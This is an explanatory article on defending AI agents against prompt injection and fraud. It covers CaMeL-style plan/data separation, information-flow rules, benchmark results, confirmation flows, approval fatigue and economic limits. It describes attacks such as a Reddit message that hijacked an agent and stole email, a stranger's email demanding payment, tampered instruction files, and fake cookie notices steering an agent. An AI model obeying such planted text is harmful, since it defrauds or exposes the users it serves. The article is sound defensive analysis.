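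Perplexity has accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Several groups supported Perplexity's appeal, including Mozilla, the digital rights group EFF and the AI research group EleutherAI, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could also apply to journalists and researchers who study online platforms with tools that volunteers allow into their accounts.

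Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That rule is reasonable for a restaurant whose kitchen can't handle the orders, but less convincing for a shop that sells places in its search results, because an agent can ignore sponsored products and rank the rest by what its user wants. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

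The security concern is real. Researchers at the browser company Brave showed that a message planted on a Reddit page could take over a user's Perplexity account through Comet and steal email. Educated Guesswork doesn't dispute the danger, but compares it with the serious flaws that researchers regularly find in ordinary browsers and doubts that it alone explains the lawsuit. A signature wouldn't have prevented this attack, but it could let a shop stop one vulnerable agent without blocking the others.

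Supporters of Web Bot Auth have a good reply to part of the objection, which is that anyone with a web address can publish a key without joining a registry or making an agreement with each website. The older method of buying dedicated network addresses favoured large companies more than this does. Meunier and Major also leave signing optional and let each website decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests.

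That freedom for websites also creates a danger, because an open way to sign requests does little for a small developer if most websites copy the same list of approved agents. A website could instead admit any signed agent at a low request rate and raise the limit as the agent behaves well. A banned operator could return with a new address, so the first limit would have to be low enough that starting again isn't worthwhile. For purchases, the shop could rely more on the customer's bank and signed permission than on the agent's name, which would give an unknown agent with a well-defined task a better chance of completing it.

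## Limiting what unverified input can do

Most email arrives without a personhood credential or a signed permission, but an assistant still has to handle it. Its designers can decide what the assistant may do based on the action and where the action's data came from, rather than on who or what wrote the message.

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. A stranger has written to say that he fixed her gutter on Tuesday while she was out, and to ask her to send $180 to his account. The message sounds human, and he may have fixed the gutter, but neither gives him authority over Ana's money.

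### A plan the message cannot change

CaMeL is a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's idea of using separate models for planning and for reading untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle Ana's request like this:

1. A planning model sees Ana's request but not her email. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages, summarises them and shows Ana the result.
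2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs that program.
3. When a step involves reading a message, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary or a number.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's rules.

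Ana's plan contains no payment, so the stranger's message can't cause one. The message can affect the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. This holds even if role confusion leads the second model to treat the stranger's words as Ana's, because that model has no way to pay anybody.

Now suppose Ana reads the summary and says, "Pay for the gutter." The new plan includes a payment, and the account number and amount have to come from the message. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for this:

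**allow a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from untrusted text**

A value that combines several others is only as trusted as the least trusted of them, so copying the account number into a tidy invoice doesn't make the number safe. The rule blocks the payment until Ana enters the details herself. That protects her from a false bill, but it makes her do part of the job she wanted the assistant to do.

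The records of who may read each value protect Ana's privacy in the same way. If the stranger asks for proof that she paid her last roofer, the assistant's reply would draw on her bank statement as well as his email. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through a similar case with confidential sales figures. The reply may go only to people who could read both sources:

**{Ana, her bank} ∩ {Ana, the stranger} = {Ana}**

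The assistant therefore can't send it to the stranger without asking her.

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before the assistant reads any email. This check can also enforce an order of events, such as confirming a bill before paying it. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model gets an example of the violation and can try again. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies what happens in loops.

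### What the separation costs

An assistant that plans before it reads can't easily adapt to what it reads. If the stranger's message says the bill is in an attachment, an ordinary assistant opens the attachment, but CaMeL opens it only if the planning model's plan already covered that case.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affected success on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, which a lead agent divided among four others. With CaMeL in each agent but no rules about where data came from, task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data.

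The rules about origins have greater drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the public set of tests with hidden commands, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Randori also tracks origins, but its planning model can make an explicit exception for a particular untrusted value.

| Design | Tasks solved, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
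|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without origin rules | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with origin rules | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without exceptions | not tested | not tested | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's rules stopped the few attacks that had got past the separation, but cut task success by 29 to 33 percentage points. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a rival design, reports a similar pattern across all of AgentDojo, where CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's design solved 59 but didn't stop every attack.

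The separation alone does so well partly because most of the attacks needed an action that the plan would never contain, as when the stranger asked for money but Ana wanted only a summary. Garby and colleagues counted 97 such cases among the 144 combinations of task and attack. Even so, two such attacks succeeded against CaMeL without its rules. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained, which let the file's author control the agent again.

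In both successful attacks on Randori, a user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Knowing where the data came from doesn't help here, because the real bill and the false one would come from the same file, and the user's request covers both. The same case came up in CaMeL's original evaluation, and its designers considered it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. If Ana says "pay whatever that message asks for", the assistant can follow her instructions perfectly and still pay a fraudster. A delegated permission with a price limit would cap the loss.

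The rules also depend on accurate records of which data is untrusted. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's software could lose track of an untrusted value when the program inserted it into a longer text. In Ana's case, the stranger's account number might then count as trusted. Garby and colleagues used a proof checker to prove that Randori's interpreter correctly tracks the influence of untrusted values, but a developer still has to label each data source correctly.

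### From research to products

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system, FIDES, which chooses one step at a time and hides untrusted text from the main model. When the main model needs something from that text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed form, such as a yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden command. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When rules were enforced, FIDES using GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent. With the rules turned off, its extra machinery reduced task success by 6.3%.

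Microsoft released an experimental version for developers in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists the software's limitations. Data from unlabeled tools is treated as trusted, so if a developer forgot to label Ana's mail tool, the stranger's account number would pass the check. Once untrusted text enters the main model's context, everything that follows in that run also counts as untrusted by default. If Ana then asked the assistant to pay her rent, it might block the payment or ask her to approve it.

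Assistants can undo the separation between instructions and data when they delegate work to other agents. Suppose Ana's assistant tells a payments agent, "Deal with this bill," and pastes in the stranger's message. The payments agent's planning model treats the whole text as its user's request, including any commands from the stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every agent runs CaMeL. They fixed it by sending instructions and data separately, so the second agent's planning model never receives the stranger's words.

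In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The successes without CaMeL were mostly against older models, such as GPT-4.1, where 36.1% of attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the test can't show any benefit for that model. Attacks adapted to a particular model would probably succeed more often than this fixed set.

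Planning ahead is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen, because it can't know where each button will be. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), reports that a version of CaMeL for such agents kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model when allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

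### False information without a command

The stranger doesn't have to give any orders. Suppose Ana has told her assistant, "If anyone bills me for work on the house, add it to my list of payments due." The plan then has one branch for bills and one for everything else. A false claim about the gutter makes the assistant follow the branch for bills, which Ana approved in advance.

Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to the wrong website, even though every click followed its plan. They tried comparing the picture on the screen with the page's code and using a second model as a check. Both methods missed some attacks, and stricter versions also blocked harmless pages.

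With stricter tracking, the system can refuse a payment that the assistant would make only because a message looked like a bill, since that payment depends on untrusted text. But an assistant that never let email influence anything couldn't sort bills from birthday greetings. If the assistant adds the false bill to a list, Ana may later pay it because she believes the stranger, and no rule inside the assistant can prevent her from being deceived.

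### Asking the user somewhere else

The assistant could ask Ana to confirm the payment before making it. The safest place to ask is outside the conversation that contains the stranger's message, for example in her bank's app, because the bank can show the actual account and amount from the payment order. A misled assistant might only ask, "Pay your roofer?"

The approval also has to apply to that exact order. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a sequence in which software prepares a complete request, a person approves a short code calculated from it, and the software confirms that the request hasn't changed before acting on it. If the assistant changed $180 to $1,800 after Ana approved the order, the code would no longer match.

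The agent in Google's Chrome browser asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message, according to SecurityWeek. A separate model also compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Google Cloud says that CaMeL partly inspired this model, which sees only a description of the action, not the web page. It could therefore block a payment when Ana had asked only for a summary, without reading the stranger's message. But the veto depends on a language model's judgement, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a fixed plan does.

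Frequent permission requests make people less careful about what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't show carelessness.

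Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check its default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Ana may check a request more carefully when her own money is involved. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is a good reason to ask rarely. Rules about origins can help, because the bank could let her usual rent payment through and ask only about payments to accounts that came from a stranger's email.

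### Limits that apply to everyone

Some protections work regardless of who wrote a message or where an account number came from. They make attacks less profitable, as CAPTCHAs did even when solving one cost only a fraction of a cent.

Suppose a fraudster sends the gutter message to a million assistants at a total cost of $100, and one in 100,000 pays. That brings in ten payments of $180, or $1,800. The table shows how different limits would change the fraudster's profit. All figures are illustrative.

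| Limit | Fraudster's result | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,700 profit | None |
| Quota: assistants pay new recipients at most $50 a day | $400 profit | Larger bills need the user's attention |
| Delay: new recipients wait a day, and half of the victims cancel | $800 profit | Roofers wait for their money |
| Charge: 1 cent for each message to a stranger | $8,300 loss | A roofer who writes to 50 new customers pays 50 cents |
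| Deposit: $1 per message, which the sender loses if the recipient reports it, as 2% do | $18,300 loss | Senders must put up money and may lose it to a false report |

The charge and the deposit work well here because nearly all the messages fail. They do little against a fraudster who writes only to people with scaffolding outside their houses. If one such message in 100 succeeds, each is worth $1.80 on average, far more than the 1-cent charge or the 2 cents the fraudster loses on average from deposits. The quota still helps, because it cuts that average value to 50 cents. A fraudster could also use hijacked email accounts, so that the accounts' owners pay the charges.

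Quotas work better on what Ana's assistant pays than on what each sender can request. If each sender could request only one payment a day, a fraudster could use a thousand addresses, which is a Sybil attack. A $50 daily limit on the assistant's total payments to new recipients would hold no matter how many addresses the fraudster used. It would still allow losses of $18,250 over a year if nobody noticed, so Ana would need a monthly limit too. Fraudsters could also use up her allowance with small requests, which would delay payment to the roofer she hired.

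Delaying a payment helps only if someone could discover the fraud in the meantime; otherwise, the fraudster just gets paid later. Ana might check whether anyone touched the gutter, or her bank might receive complaints about the account from other victims.

### Humanness in a risk score

Fraud teams already combine many weak signals into a risk score, so they might reasonably ask why they should leave out humanness. Google likewise describes Chrome's protection as a mix of fixed rules and probabilistic checks.

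A weak signal can improve a score, but often not by much. Suppose 5% of payment requests from strangers are fraudulent, and honest requests are 1.2 times as likely as fraudulent ones to pass a test of humanness. A pass lowers the probability of fraud from 5% to about 4.2%. Suppose the receiving account is also new, and new accounts are ten times as common among fraudulent requests as among honest ones. The probability of fraud is then about 34% without the humanness test and 30% with a pass, so the bank should check the payment in both cases.

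The score can soundly include humanness if the fraud team has recently measured how well it works on the same kind of request, including against attackers who try to look human. The score also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. For example, one program that disguises a bot may produce both natural-looking typing and natural-looking pointer movement.

Most importantly, the signal should affect only how much checking a request gets, not whether the rules apply to it. A bank could reasonably use it to decide which payments to review first, and it is also useful for turning away undisguised bots at a login page. But if a human-sounding message let the assistant skip Ana's confirmation, fraudsters would work on sounding human, and the measured ratio of 1.2 would soon be out of date.

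Apparent humanness could even be a reason to trust a payment request less. Many honest invoices come from billing software, so a chatty message about a gutter might be more suspicious than a bill that no person wrote.
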